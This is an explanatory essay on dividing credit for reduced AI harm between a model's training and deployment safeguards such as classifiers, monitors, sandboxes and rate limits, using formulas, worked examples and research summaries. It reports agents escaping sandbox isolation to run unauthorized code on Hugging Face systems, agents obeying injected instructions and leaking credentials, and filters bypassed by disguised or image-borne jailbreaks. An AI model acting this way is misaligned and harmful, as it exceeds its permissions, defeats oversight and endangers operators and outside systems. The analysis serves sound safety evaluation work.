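# Crediting safeguards and monitors to the AI model or to its deployment in harm estimates

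## The model, the safeguards around it, and the harm that is measured

A company that offers a chatbot or AI agent to the public usually puts safeguards around the trained neural network: it screens requests and answers with other programs, limits what the network can do on a computer, sets rules on who may use it and how heavily, and bans accounts that break those rules. Training can make the network itself less likely to do harm, and the safeguards can stop harm that it would otherwise do. When harm from the service is low or falls, anyone estimating it therefore has to work out how much of that is due to the network and how much to the safeguards.

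Suppose two services each receive 10,000 risky requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Service A's model answers 2% of them harmfully, which makes 200 harmful answers, and a filter stops 90% of those, so 20 reach users. Service B has no filter, but its model answers only 0.2% of the requests harmfully, so 20 reach users there too. If all the answers are equally dangerous, the two services cause the same harm, and an outsider who counts the harmful answers users receive will get the same number for both. But Service A's model answers harmfully ten times as often, so Service A would cause ten times as much harm if its filter failed.

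### The terms of the estimate

The *model* is the trained network itself, meaning its weights and the behaviour that training has given them. Weights are the numbers that determine which output the network produces for a given input. The *deployment* is the running service built on a model, including its prompts, tools, filters, access rules and users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, draw nearly the same line. They define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, and their example is a general-purpose model joined to content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot. "Deployment" is a little wider, since it also takes in who the users are. (The EU AI Act has legal definitions of its own.)

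A model's *disposition* is how likely it is to produce harmful behaviour in a given situation. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such a tendency a propensity and distinguish it from capability, which is what the model is able to do. A model may be able to write working malware but almost never do so when asked. They also warn that common tests can confuse a propensity with a refusal or policy mechanism. A refusal that the model learned in training is part of its disposition. A filter that replaces the model's answer with a polite refusal leaves the disposition unchanged, though the user may see much the same message.

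*Exposure* is how often, by whom and with what tools people use the deployed model in situations where harm is possible. *Severity* is how bad the harm is when it happens. Safety engineers already work with a pair of terms like these: as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and they count as mitigation anything that lowers either. To see where a safeguard acts, it helps to split the probability further:

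$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i n_i \times q_i \times (1 - b_i) \times s_i$$

Each *i* is a kind of situation, such as "a novice asks plainly for malware" or "an agent with access to company files reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction". The number n is how often the situation arises, q is the chance that the model acts harmfully in it, b is the chance that a safeguard stops the harmful act before it takes effect, and s is the severity of an act that isn't stopped. The formula gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × s for Service A and 10,000 × 0.002 × 1 × s for Service B, both of which equal 20 × s. The *residual harm* is the formula's result when all the safeguards are working.

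The sum over situations matters because q can vary widely between them. Suppose 9,000 of Service A's requests are blunt and its model refuses them all, while 1,000 are disguised and the model answers 20% of those harmfully. That again makes 200 harmful answers, or 2% overall. If the number of disguised requests doubles, the model gives 400 harmful answers to 11,000 requests, and its average rate rises to 3.6% even though its weights haven't changed. An average like "2% harmful" therefore partly reflects exposure, and two models are only comparable on the same mix of requests.

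Very small values of q also matter when n is large. If each of 100 million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, about 100 harmful answers can be expected, but a test with a few thousand prompts would most likely find none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, motivated by deployment to hundreds of millions of users.

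*Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports tests of a set of filters against jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get harmful help despite the safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. These rates give q = 0.86 and b = 1 − 0.044/0.86, or about 0.95. The 86% comes from attacks built to defeat the model's safety training, so it would greatly overestimate q for ordinary traffic.

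The term b applies only to cases in which the model acts harmfully. A filter could flag 90% of all 10,000 risky requests and still do badly on the 200 that Service A's model answers. If it caught only half of those, 100 harmful answers would reach users instead of 20, and most of its flags would fall on requests the model was going to refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found this pattern across several common filters. So b has to be measured on requests the model answers, and a value measured with one model may not hold for another. Service B's operator could not assume that installing Service A's filter would cut Service B's harmful answers from 20 to 2, because the few requests that get past a more cautious model may well be the best disguised, and the filter may miss those too.

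### Safeguards and the terms they change

A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the harm a deployment causes. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into model-level measures (filtering the training data and further training after the initial stage), deployment-level measures (monitoring and access control), and the evaluations developers use to make release decisions. For the purpose of credit, a safeguard is model-level if it would still be present when somebody copied the weights and ran them on another computer.

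| Safeguard | Level | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model | q |
| Filtering of training data, unlearning | Model | q, sometimes s |
| Input and output classifiers | Deployment | b |
| Monitoring followed by bans | Deployment | n, after a delay |
| Permission limits and sandboxes | Deployment | b or s |
| Rate limits | Deployment | n |
| Identity checks and access tiers | Deployment | n |

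Refusal training shows the model examples of declining harmful requests, or rewards it for declining them, until it does so by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods in its report on such mitigations and notes that they change how the model responds but leave the underlying capability in place. Rephrasing a request can therefore get round the training, and further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove the capability. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure may fail to give it (a lower q) or give a version too vague to be much use (a lower s).

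*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) groups refusal training with monitoring because both gate a capability, and separates them from measures that stop the model from having the capability at all. That grouping is sensible for someone worried about what an attacker could extract from the model. It is less useful for dividing credit between the model and its deployment, because refusal training goes wherever the weights go, while a monitor stays with the service.

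A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads a request, an answer or both and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the exchange or sends it for a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose classifier first reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it, so the service can cut the answer off partway. Separate classifiers are now standard for frontier models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

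Some classifiers, known as probes, read the model's internal activations instead of its text. They still count toward b, because the weights run without them and they therefore fail the copying test. When a classifier blocks a request before the model sees it, it is cleaner to count the block under b than to lower n to the number of requests that reach the model. Then n remains the number of requests people send, and q stands for what the model would have done. However, the service then has no record of q for the blocked requests, so someone has to run them through the model separately to find out.

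Lowering the threshold raises b but also blocks more harmless requests, which the formula leaves out. A filter that blocked everything would therefore get the best possible score on expected harm. Anthropic's first classifiers added 0.38% to the refusal rate on harmless queries, and the newer system from Cunningham and colleagues refuses about 0.05% of production traffic.

A monitor reviews conversations or actions, often after they have happened, and flags suspicious ones. It can compare many conversations from one account and detect a pattern that no single exchange shows. A person or an automated process then decides how to respond, often with a ban. (Some authors, including Karne, also use "monitor" for programs that block immediately; those are classifiers in the sense above.) A ban cannot undo the harmful answers that led to the flag, because they have already reached the user, but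 it lowers n by preventing later requests. If a user would have sent 100 risky requests and the ban comes after the tenth, n for that user drops from 100 to 10, unless the user opens another account.

Permission limits restrict what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. The Frontier Model Forum lists limited network access, restricted file permissions and human approval before code runs. When an agent tries to delete a company's records and the computer rejects the command, the limit has worked through b. When the agent deletes a disposable copy of the records in a sandbox (an isolated environment), the action succeeds but does little harm, and the limit has worked through s. Bengio and colleagues point out that sandboxing is not always possible, because some applications require the system to act directly in the world.

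Rate limits lower n by capping how many requests an account can send in a given time. They do little against a person who needs a single harmful answer and gets it on the first try. They matter more when an attacker has to try hundreds of phrasings before one works, or wants harmful output in bulk. Identity checks and access tiers also affect n, by changing who can send requests. Both can change the mix of situations as well as the total, which is a reason to estimate n separately for each situation.

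### One total and many explanations

If an observer knows only that 20 of 10,000 risky requests led to harm, they can calculate that q × (1 − b) is 0.002, but not q or b separately. Service A fits this total with q at 2% and b at 90%, and Service B fits it with q at 0.2% and no filter. A model with q at 20% also fits if its filter has b at 99%. Counting more outcomes would make the 0.002 more precise, but separating q from b requires a different measurement, such as running the model with the filter off or examining what the filter blocked. Likewise, if the 20 drops to 10 in a month when the developer both retrained the model and updated the filter, the total does not show which change caused the reduction. When several safeguards would each have stopped the same answer, each one's share of the credit depends on the rule used to divide it, even if the measurements are complete.

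Someone comparing models mainly wants q, since a buyer may run the model behind quite different filters. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes a related distinction between evaluations of a model's outputs alone and evaluations of its effects on users and connected systems. Some benchmarks separate the model from the safeguards around it. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines "bare models" as models with no external guardrails and "AI systems" as models that may come with them. In one set of its results, MLCommons graded Mistral Large 24.11, an older model, "Fair" by itself and "Good" with output moderation, so the "Good" grade does not describe the weights alone.

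Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent.sh, left out of the score any prompt that a provider had blocked before the model saw it, because "it is not the model refusing". This avoids crediting the model for the provider's blocking, but different models may then be scored on slightly different sets of prompts. If a provider tends to block the bluntest requests, which its model would probably have refused, excluding them makes the model look a little worse than it is. Only three prompts were affected in this study, so the effect must be small.

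A forecaster who wants next month's harm from one service can use the total without dividing the credit, as long as n stays about the same and nothing else changes. But filters break, attackers share new jailbreaks, and developers swap in new models, and each of these changes affects a different term. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to model residual risk by comparing the protected system with an unprotected baseline and checking which factors change the result most. For Service A, that factor would be b, because a drop from 90% to 80% would double the harm.

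Responsibility depends on who controls each term, and different companies often control different terms. A developer sets q through training. A business that builds its own product on the model may choose the tools, permissions, users and perhaps the filter. Suppose such a business runs Service A's model without the filter, and 200 harmful answers reach people instead of 20. The developer can reply that a filter was available, and the business can reply that the model wrote the answers. The developer has even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such weights or make users adopt later fixes, and that people can remove the trained refusals. The download does not include the developer's filters or account bans, so whoever runs the copy sets b.

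## Arguments for crediting the model or the deployment, with a worked example

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that most questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. Its leading example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model has no access to. So a model that refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones.

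The phisher and an honest marketer are different situations in the formula for expected harm, but the model receives the same text from both, so q must be the same for both. If 1,000 people ask for a persuasive email and 10 are phishers, the model can stop the 10 only by also refusing the other 990. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation, pointing out that a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

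They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to have models refuse all such images, since this would burden honest users far less than refusing all emails. Much of the argument therefore concerns how much refusals burden honest users.

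The argument also counts against many deployment-level safeguards. A classifier that reads one request and one answer has no more information about the phisher's plan than the model has. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that have more information, such as analysts who review hundreds of queries from one account, email scanners, and lists of malicious web addresses. A recipient's email scanner is part of neither the model nor the deployment. It lowers s, the severity term, for emails written by people as well as by AI. If phishing losses fall because scanners have improved, neither the chatbot's developer nor its operator should get the credit.

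### Replies and later positions

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made some important points and some mistaken ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that aligning models is not useless.

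Newer training methods reduce the problem of missing context. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This approach fails easily when users hide their intent. The newer training focuses on whether the output is safe, since a model can often answer a question about biology or cybersecurity safely in general terms. The model then needs to know less about who is asking. But this doesn't help with the phishing email, which contains no dangerous detail to leave out.

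One could also give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the security principle of giving each component as little access as possible. Their wording in that article is softer than before, but their position has changed less. They write that they "are not against model alignment" and credit it with reducing harmful outputs and hindering casual attackers, but they still place the main defences downstream of the model. They also extend the claim from misuse to misalignment, where an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment and makes society's resilience central. O'Keefe's posts in the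 year after his reply include no retraction.

The extension to misalignment is harder to defend. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment. One difficulty is that b, the chance that a safeguard stops a harmful act, depends partly on what the model can do. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, describe how agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests crossed their isolation boundaries in July 2026 and ran unauthorized code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents escaped a sandbox that would have held a weaker model.

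Building safety into the model, as the opposite view recommends, also leaves gaps. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) accepts that training can change a model's behaviour substantially, but points out that even a well-aligned model will meet hazards its training did not cover. If nothing outside the model can stop the robot then, it carries out the unsafe action.

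### Whether a model ever acts alone

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argued in a lecture that only systems act, never a language model alone. The model is a function that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text, and it does nothing until somebody supplies a prompt and a method of choosing from those probabilities. Even the "bare" model in a benchmark is a small system that the testers put together.

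This is right, so any value of q describes a model with a particular prompt and particular tools. The weights can still deserve credit. If testers change only the weights, any difference in harmful answers beyond chance is due to the weights.

Two recent benchmarks have made this kind of comparison for agents. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 128 test cases in which an agent doing an ordinary job meets a malicious instruction in something it has to process, such as a message or a configuration file. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% of runs in the Nanobot harness. *HarnessRisk* concludes that safety is a property of the combination of model and harness.

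Their results also show a large effect of the model. Four models ran in all three harnesses. Attack success ranged from 24% for MiniMax M3 to 67% for Kimi K2.6 when averaged over the harnesses, and from 33% in Nanobot to 55% in OpenClaw when averaged over the models. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every harness, though barely in one of them. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness in this set, but that could change with other models or harnesses.

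Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. They paired each risky task with a harmless twin to avoid mistaking inability for caution, since an agent that can't install a software package also can't leak a password while installing it. Agents that did about equally well on the twins still differed markedly in how much harm they caused. The harness made more difference to the safety of stronger models, while weaker models stayed vulnerable in every harness. So there may be no general answer to how much of an agent's safety comes from its harness.

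In some deployments the model's disposition hardly matters. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post that defends the system view, describes a program whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable or badly disposed the model is, the worst it can do is give a wrong label, and the credit belongs to the engineer who restricted the outputs.

Other cases are less clear than the papers describing them suggest. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) blames deployment for the harm done by a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The paper partly attributes this to bias inherited from past hiring decisions. If the tool learned that bias in training, the copying test assigns it to the model. The lack of human oversight, which the paper also mentions, belongs to the deployment.

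Giving credit for a reduction in harm also doesn't prove that a service is safe. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) follows the engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of the whole system, and adds that a security measure can contribute to safety without establishing it. A filter might deserve credit for stopping hundreds of harmful answers and still miss too many for the service to be safe.

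### Dividing 820 prevented answers

Most of this dispute is about where to put the next defence. Dividing the credit for harm that existing safeguards already prevent is a separate problem. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to four versions of a service and counts the harmful answers that reach the user:

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without refusal training | 900 | 180 |
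| With refusal training | 200 | 80 |

Together the two safeguards prevent 820 harmful answers. If the developer counts the training first, the training gets credit for the drop from 900 to 200, which is 700 answers, and the filter gets the remaining 120. If the developer counts the filter first, the filter gets credit for the drop from 900 to 180, which is 720 answers, and the training gets the remaining 100. Both calculations are correct, so a company could report whichever one gives more credit to the product it wants to promote.

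Following the individual requests shows why they differ. Assume that the filter stops the same requests whichever model is behind it. Then, of the 900 harmful answers, 100 are prevented only by the training, 120 only by the filter, and 80 by neither. Either safeguard alone would have prevented the other 600, so whichever one the developer counts first gets credit for all 600.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. The training gets (700 + 100)/2 = 400 and the filter gets (120 + 720)/2 = 420. In effect each safeguard keeps the answers that it alone prevents and takes half of the shared 600. For n components the general formula is

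$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all components, v(S) is the number of harmful answers that the components in S prevent together, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before component i. Researchers already use the method on AI agents. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), for example, divides an agent's performance among modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection.

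*Compositional RL* (2026) lists the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and a component's share in a combined problem is the sum of its shares in the separate problems. These are reasonable conditions to put on a rule, but nothing in the four measurements requires them. The equal division of the 600 comes from the second condition. A developer who trained the model years before installing the filter could reasonably say that the training had already prevented those 600 answers.

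The Shapley split also depends on how finely we divide the service into components. Suppose the operator installs a second, identical copy of the filter, which stops nothing that the original doesn't stop. The service still lets 80 harmful answers through. But because the split now averages over three components, the training's share falls by a quarter, from 400 to 300, and the two filters get 260 each.

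### Overlap and the rule from process safety

If the two safeguards failed independently, 40 harmful answers would remain. The training lets through 200 of 900, or two ninths, and the filter lets through 180 of 900, or one fifth. Two ninths of one fifth of 900 is 40. The actual number is 80 because the requests that get past the training are also harder for the filter to catch. The filter stops 80% of the harmful answers from the untrained model but only 60% of those from the trained one.

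The safeguards' failures can overlap even if neither safeguard copies the other, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose that 600 of the 900 requests are blunt and 300 are disguised. The trained model refuses all the blunt ones and answers 200 of the disguised ones. The filter misses 10% of the blunt ones and 40% of the disguised ones, for a total of 60 + 120 = 180. Even if the failures are independent within each group, 200 × 0.4 = 80 harmful answers get past both. These totals match the table, and the extra 40 come entirely from mixing easy and hard requests.

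Separating the groups also changes how credit is divided. On the blunt requests, the Shapley shares are 330 for the training and 270 for the filter. On the disguised ones, the filter's share is about twice the training's, at 150 to 70. The combined shares, 400 for the training and 420 for the filter, are too close to show this difference. A service that attracts mostly skilled attackers would have a very different split from one that attracts mostly careless ones.

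Chemical engineers handle a similar problem with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one accident scenario at a time and multiplies how often the initiating event happens by the chance that each safeguard fails. *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), counts a safeguard as a layer of protection only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the components of other layers. Primatech, a process-safety firm, says that only such layers may be credited with reducing risk. Dowell (2010), in *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*, traces the required attributes to two Center for Chemical Process Safety books, the textbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) and a set of guidelines from 2007.

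GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of a plant controller that monitors the liquid level in a high-pressure vessel and closes a valve if the level gets too low. Otherwise, escaping pressure could rupture the equipment downstream. A low-level alarm counts as an independent layer because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, so it still works when the controller has failed. If both relied on one sensor, a single fault could disable both, and multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk.

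If the safeguards fail independently, the order in which they are counted also doesn't matter, as long as credit is expressed as a factor. The training would divide the harm by 4.5 and the filter would divide it by 5, whichever was counted first. In the table, the filter divides the harm by 5 when it works alone but only by 2.5 when it is added to the trained model, so an engineer has no single factor to use for the filter.

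Taking one scenario at a time would help here. An engineer who multiplied the overall rates would predict 40 harmful answers, half the true number. Treating blunt and disguised requests as separate scenarios would give the correct counts of 0 for blunt requests and 80 for disguised ones. Primatech similarly notes that the same safeguard may qualify as an independent layer in one scenario but not in another.

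In a chemical plant, a sensor and an alarm may fail together by chance, but someone attacking an AI service may rewrite a request until it gets past both safeguards. Failure rates measured on ordinary traffic would then be too low, even for safeguards that share no components. Auditing is a weak point in plants too. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, engineers often don't work out how to audit a layer until someone has to do it. For an AI service, an outside auditor would need the operator's permission to run the model with the filter off.

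### Four rules for giving credit

The copying test credits a reduction to the model if it remains when the weights are copied, which amounts to counting the training first. Someone who copies the trained model and runs it without the filter gets 200 harmful answers, so the model gets credit for 700 and the filter for 120. This is the right calculation for a developer who is deciding whether to publish the weights, or who fears that someone will steal them. But it understates the filter's value, because the filter would have stopped most of the same requests if the training had failed.

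Removing a component and measuring what happens gives much smaller numbers. Harmful answers rise from 80 to 200 without the filter and from 80 to 180 without the training, so the filter gets credit for preventing 120 and the training for preventing 100. Neither gets credit for the 600 that either would prevent alone. An operator deciding whether the filter is worth its running cost needs the 120 figure, at least while the training remains effective. But as a general rule for assigning credit, removal gives strange results. Two identical filters would each get no credit, because removing either one changes nothing. A monitor that flags accounts and the staff who ban them would each get credit for the whole reduction, because neither achieves anything without the other.

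The second pattern, in which components help each other, also occurs in practice. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested five components of an agent's instructions in all 32 combinations and found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. These cases violate submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. The experiments measured task performance rather than harm, but they are a reason not to assume that safeguards always overlap. Each additional component also doubles the number of combinations to test.

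A rule based on control credits whoever decides whether a safeguard is present. If one company trains the model and another adds the filter, the rule separates the two safeguards but doesn't determine who gets the shared 600. If one company does both, it gets all 820, and the rule doesn't divide that credit between the model and the deployment. Control is more useful for assigning duties. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the principle of the "least cost avoider", which puts a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if another party's safeguards have prevented more harm so far. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also suspect that the idea of model-level safety has lasted because it would simplify liability, with a company paying only when its model's guarantee failed.

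The choice between these rules should depend on the purpose of the estimate. In the example, a forecaster who expects no changes needs only the 80, and an insurer worried about a day when the filter is down needs the 200. A buyer with a different filter can use neither the 120 nor the 420 and needs a new test. A Shapley split makes sense when somebody has to divide a fixed sum, such as a safety budget shared between two teams, and wants a rule that treats both alike. Since readers have different purposes, a developer helps them more by publishing all four numbers than by publishing a percentage of credit.

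### Borderline mechanisms

Some safeguards sit between the model and the deployment, and the rules can disagree about them.

| Mechanism | Stays with copied weights? | Term it changes | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | q | Whoever builds the service |
| Classifier that reads activations | No | b | Whoever runs the weights |
| Steering of activations during use | No | q | Whoever runs the weights |
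| Safety direction written into the weights | Yes | q | Anyone who can edit the weights |
| Rerouting to another model | No | b, sometimes s | Whoever operates the service |

A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, such as an instruction not to discuss weapons. By the copying test it belongs to the deployment, but it works only by changing what the model writes. Suppose a prompt cuts the trained model's harmful answers from 200 to 120 but has no effect on a model that never learned to follow instructions. The reduction of 80 then depends on both the prompt and the training. For an estimate of one service, the simplest approach is to count the prompt as a deployment-level safeguard and state q with the prompt in place. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns against relying on such instructions alone. It recommends that the harness be able to override the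 model and wait for a human decision when, for example, an agent asks for credentials.

The harness can also change q in less obvious ways. Bai and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 released secret credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They suggest that their three harnesses differed in how they showed the model where a message came from and what it had authority to do. If that explains the result, part of the better harness's benefit came from helping the model refuse, which a count of blocked actions would miss. Bai and colleagues note that individual runs like these do not establish the cause.

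The removal test, like the copying test, assigns classifiers that read the model's activations to the deployment. The control test gives a less clear answer, because a business that reaches the model only through the developer's interface usually can't see the activations and so can't install such a classifier itself. The classifier also depends on one model's internal representations, so its developer would have to retest it, and perhaps retrain it, after any change to the weights. By the standard of process safety, it would have trouble qualifying as an independent layer because it shares components with the model it guards. A model that reviews its own conversations has the same problem.

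Researchers can also use what they find in the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes using such internal structures for monitoring, or intervening directly on the activations or the weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) computes a "safety direction" from a small set of harmful and harmless instructions and writes it permanently into the weights without further training. The model then refuses more harmful requests. The copying test credits the deployment if an operator adds a similar direction to the activations while the service is running, but credits the model if the operator saves it into the weights, even if the answers are the same. The result therefore depends on where the safeguard is stored, which matters a great deal if the weights leave the operator's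 control and very little otherwise.

Rerouting sends a suspicious request to a second model, often a more cautious or less capable one. In the worked example, the filter blocks 120 of the trained model's 200 harmful answers. Suppose the service instead sends those 120 requests to a second model, which answers 10% of them harmfully. Those 12 harmful answers and the 80 that the filter missed make 92, so the reduction is 108 instead of 120. If the second model also knows less, its 12 answers may be less useful to an attacker, which would lower s.

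None of those 108 prevented answers should be credited to the first model, although a user who sees only the product's name might well credit it. Within the deployment, the reduction depends on both the router and the second model's disposition. If the second model answered everything the first would have answered, rerouting would prevent nothing. Harm will rise if the operator later replaces the second model with a less cautious one, even though the first model and the filter are unchanged.

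## Two experiments that separate a filter's work from the model's

The worked example used four counts of harmful answers, two of them with the filter switched off, but published results often give only one figure for the filter and the model together. Two studies from August 2026 broke such combined figures down. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a protected model's refusals came from its filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a model and tested whether they fail on the same requests.

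### Counting blocks and refusals separately

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a filter reads each request before the model does. If the filter labels the request unsafe, the software returns a fixed sentence and never sends the request to the model. Otherwise the model receives the original request and either answers or refuses. A request therefore can't be both blocked by the filter and refused by the model, so the two counts add up to all the refusals that users see.

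Anyone who runs the filter knows its fixed sentence and can find the blocks by searching the stored responses for exact matches. A language model then judges which of the other responses are refusals. Zhang and colleagues warn against looser matching, which would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. The method needs no new queries, so researchers can apply it to old experiments. Outsiders have a harder job, but Hackett and Garraghan, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, could usually tell blocks from refusals by status codes, response times and writing style.

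The filter was WildGuard, which accepts only text. Zhang and colleagues placed it in front of two small open-weight models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. In each condition they sent 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The settings differ in what the filter could read:

| What the filter reads | Blocks per 100 requests | Refusals by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
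|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard never receives a request that is in an image, so training it on more harmful text would not help. The filter also let through all 200 harmless image requests that Zhang and colleagues tried, so its decision was the same whatever the image contained.

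When an attacker disguises a text request, the filter and the model both receive the disguised version, as they would in a real service. In this case, the filter produced fewer than half of the refusals.

The 99% figure comes from a test in which the evaluator gave the filter the plain request from the benchmark but gave the model the disguised one. No real service can do this, because its filter would first have to undo the disguise. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to evaluation code that uses a single prompt field for every stage of a defence, so it can't record both the attacker's message and the benchmark's request. They also examined the code of four other projects and found similar risks in how some of it stored requests. They found no published result that was too high for this reason, so nobody knows how common the error is.

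Zhang and colleagues planned this analysis only after collecting the data. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 20 conditions they had not yet examined, and the predictions held. An independent repeat of the experiment also gave 28 to 30 blocks for disguised requests and 98 for plain ones.

The total number of refusals doesn't show how many came from the filter. When the harmful requests were in images, WildGuard and InternVL3-8B together refused 91 of 100. Zhang and colleagues then replaced WildGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that can read images, and the total rose to 100. The totals are close, but the model made all 91 refusals with WildGuard, while GuardReasoner-VL made 99 of the 100 itself. An operator who saw only the 91 might keep WildGuard and switch to a different model. With Pixtral-12B behind WildGuard, 59% of the image requests got harmful answers, compared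 with 7% for InternVL3-8B.

### Refusals produced and harm prevented

The filter's share of refusals is different from its share of the prevented harm. Zhang and colleagues are explicit about this: "This paper measures attribution and does not answer efficacy". Because the filter acts first, it gets the credit for every request that both it and the model would have refused, which is the order problem from the worked example. To find out how much harm the filter prevents, one has to compare attack success (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) with and without it. Zhang and colleagues report both figures:

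| Model | Request sent as | Filter | Blocks per 100 requests | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | WildGuard | 100 | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | WildGuard | 100 | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | Text | WildGuard | 100 | 45% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | Image | WildGuard | 0 | 60% | 59% |
| Pixtral-12B | Image | GuardReasoner-VL | 98 | 60% | 2% |

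WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised text requests to each model, so it accounted for every refusal. But it prevented about 3 harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, 5 from InternVL3-8B and 45 from Pixtral-12B. About 97 of the 100 requests it blocked for Qwen3-VL-8B would not have got a harmful answer even without the filter. Those blocks are still useful as insurance in case someone weakens the model's refusals by further training. The filter would presumably still block the same requests, and the Pixtral-12B figures give some idea of how many harmful answers it would then prevent.

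The filter blocks no fewer harmless requests when the model behind it is cautious. WildGuard, placed in front of InternVL3-8B, blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless text requests and 78 of 100 harmless ones chosen because they sound alarming. An operator of that model would therefore accept many wrong refusals to prevent about 5 harmful answers per 100 attacks.

The disguised requests are a more typical test of a filter under attack. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and attack success fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of disguise. The 9-point fall could be due to chance. In the formula for expected harm, b is the chance that the filter stops a request that the model would have answered harmfully. If attack success falls from 57% to 48%, b is 1 − 48/57, or about 0.16. If it falls from 51% to 31%, b is about 0.39. The first value is below the filter's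 block rate and the second is above it, so one can't use the block rate as even a cautious estimate of b.

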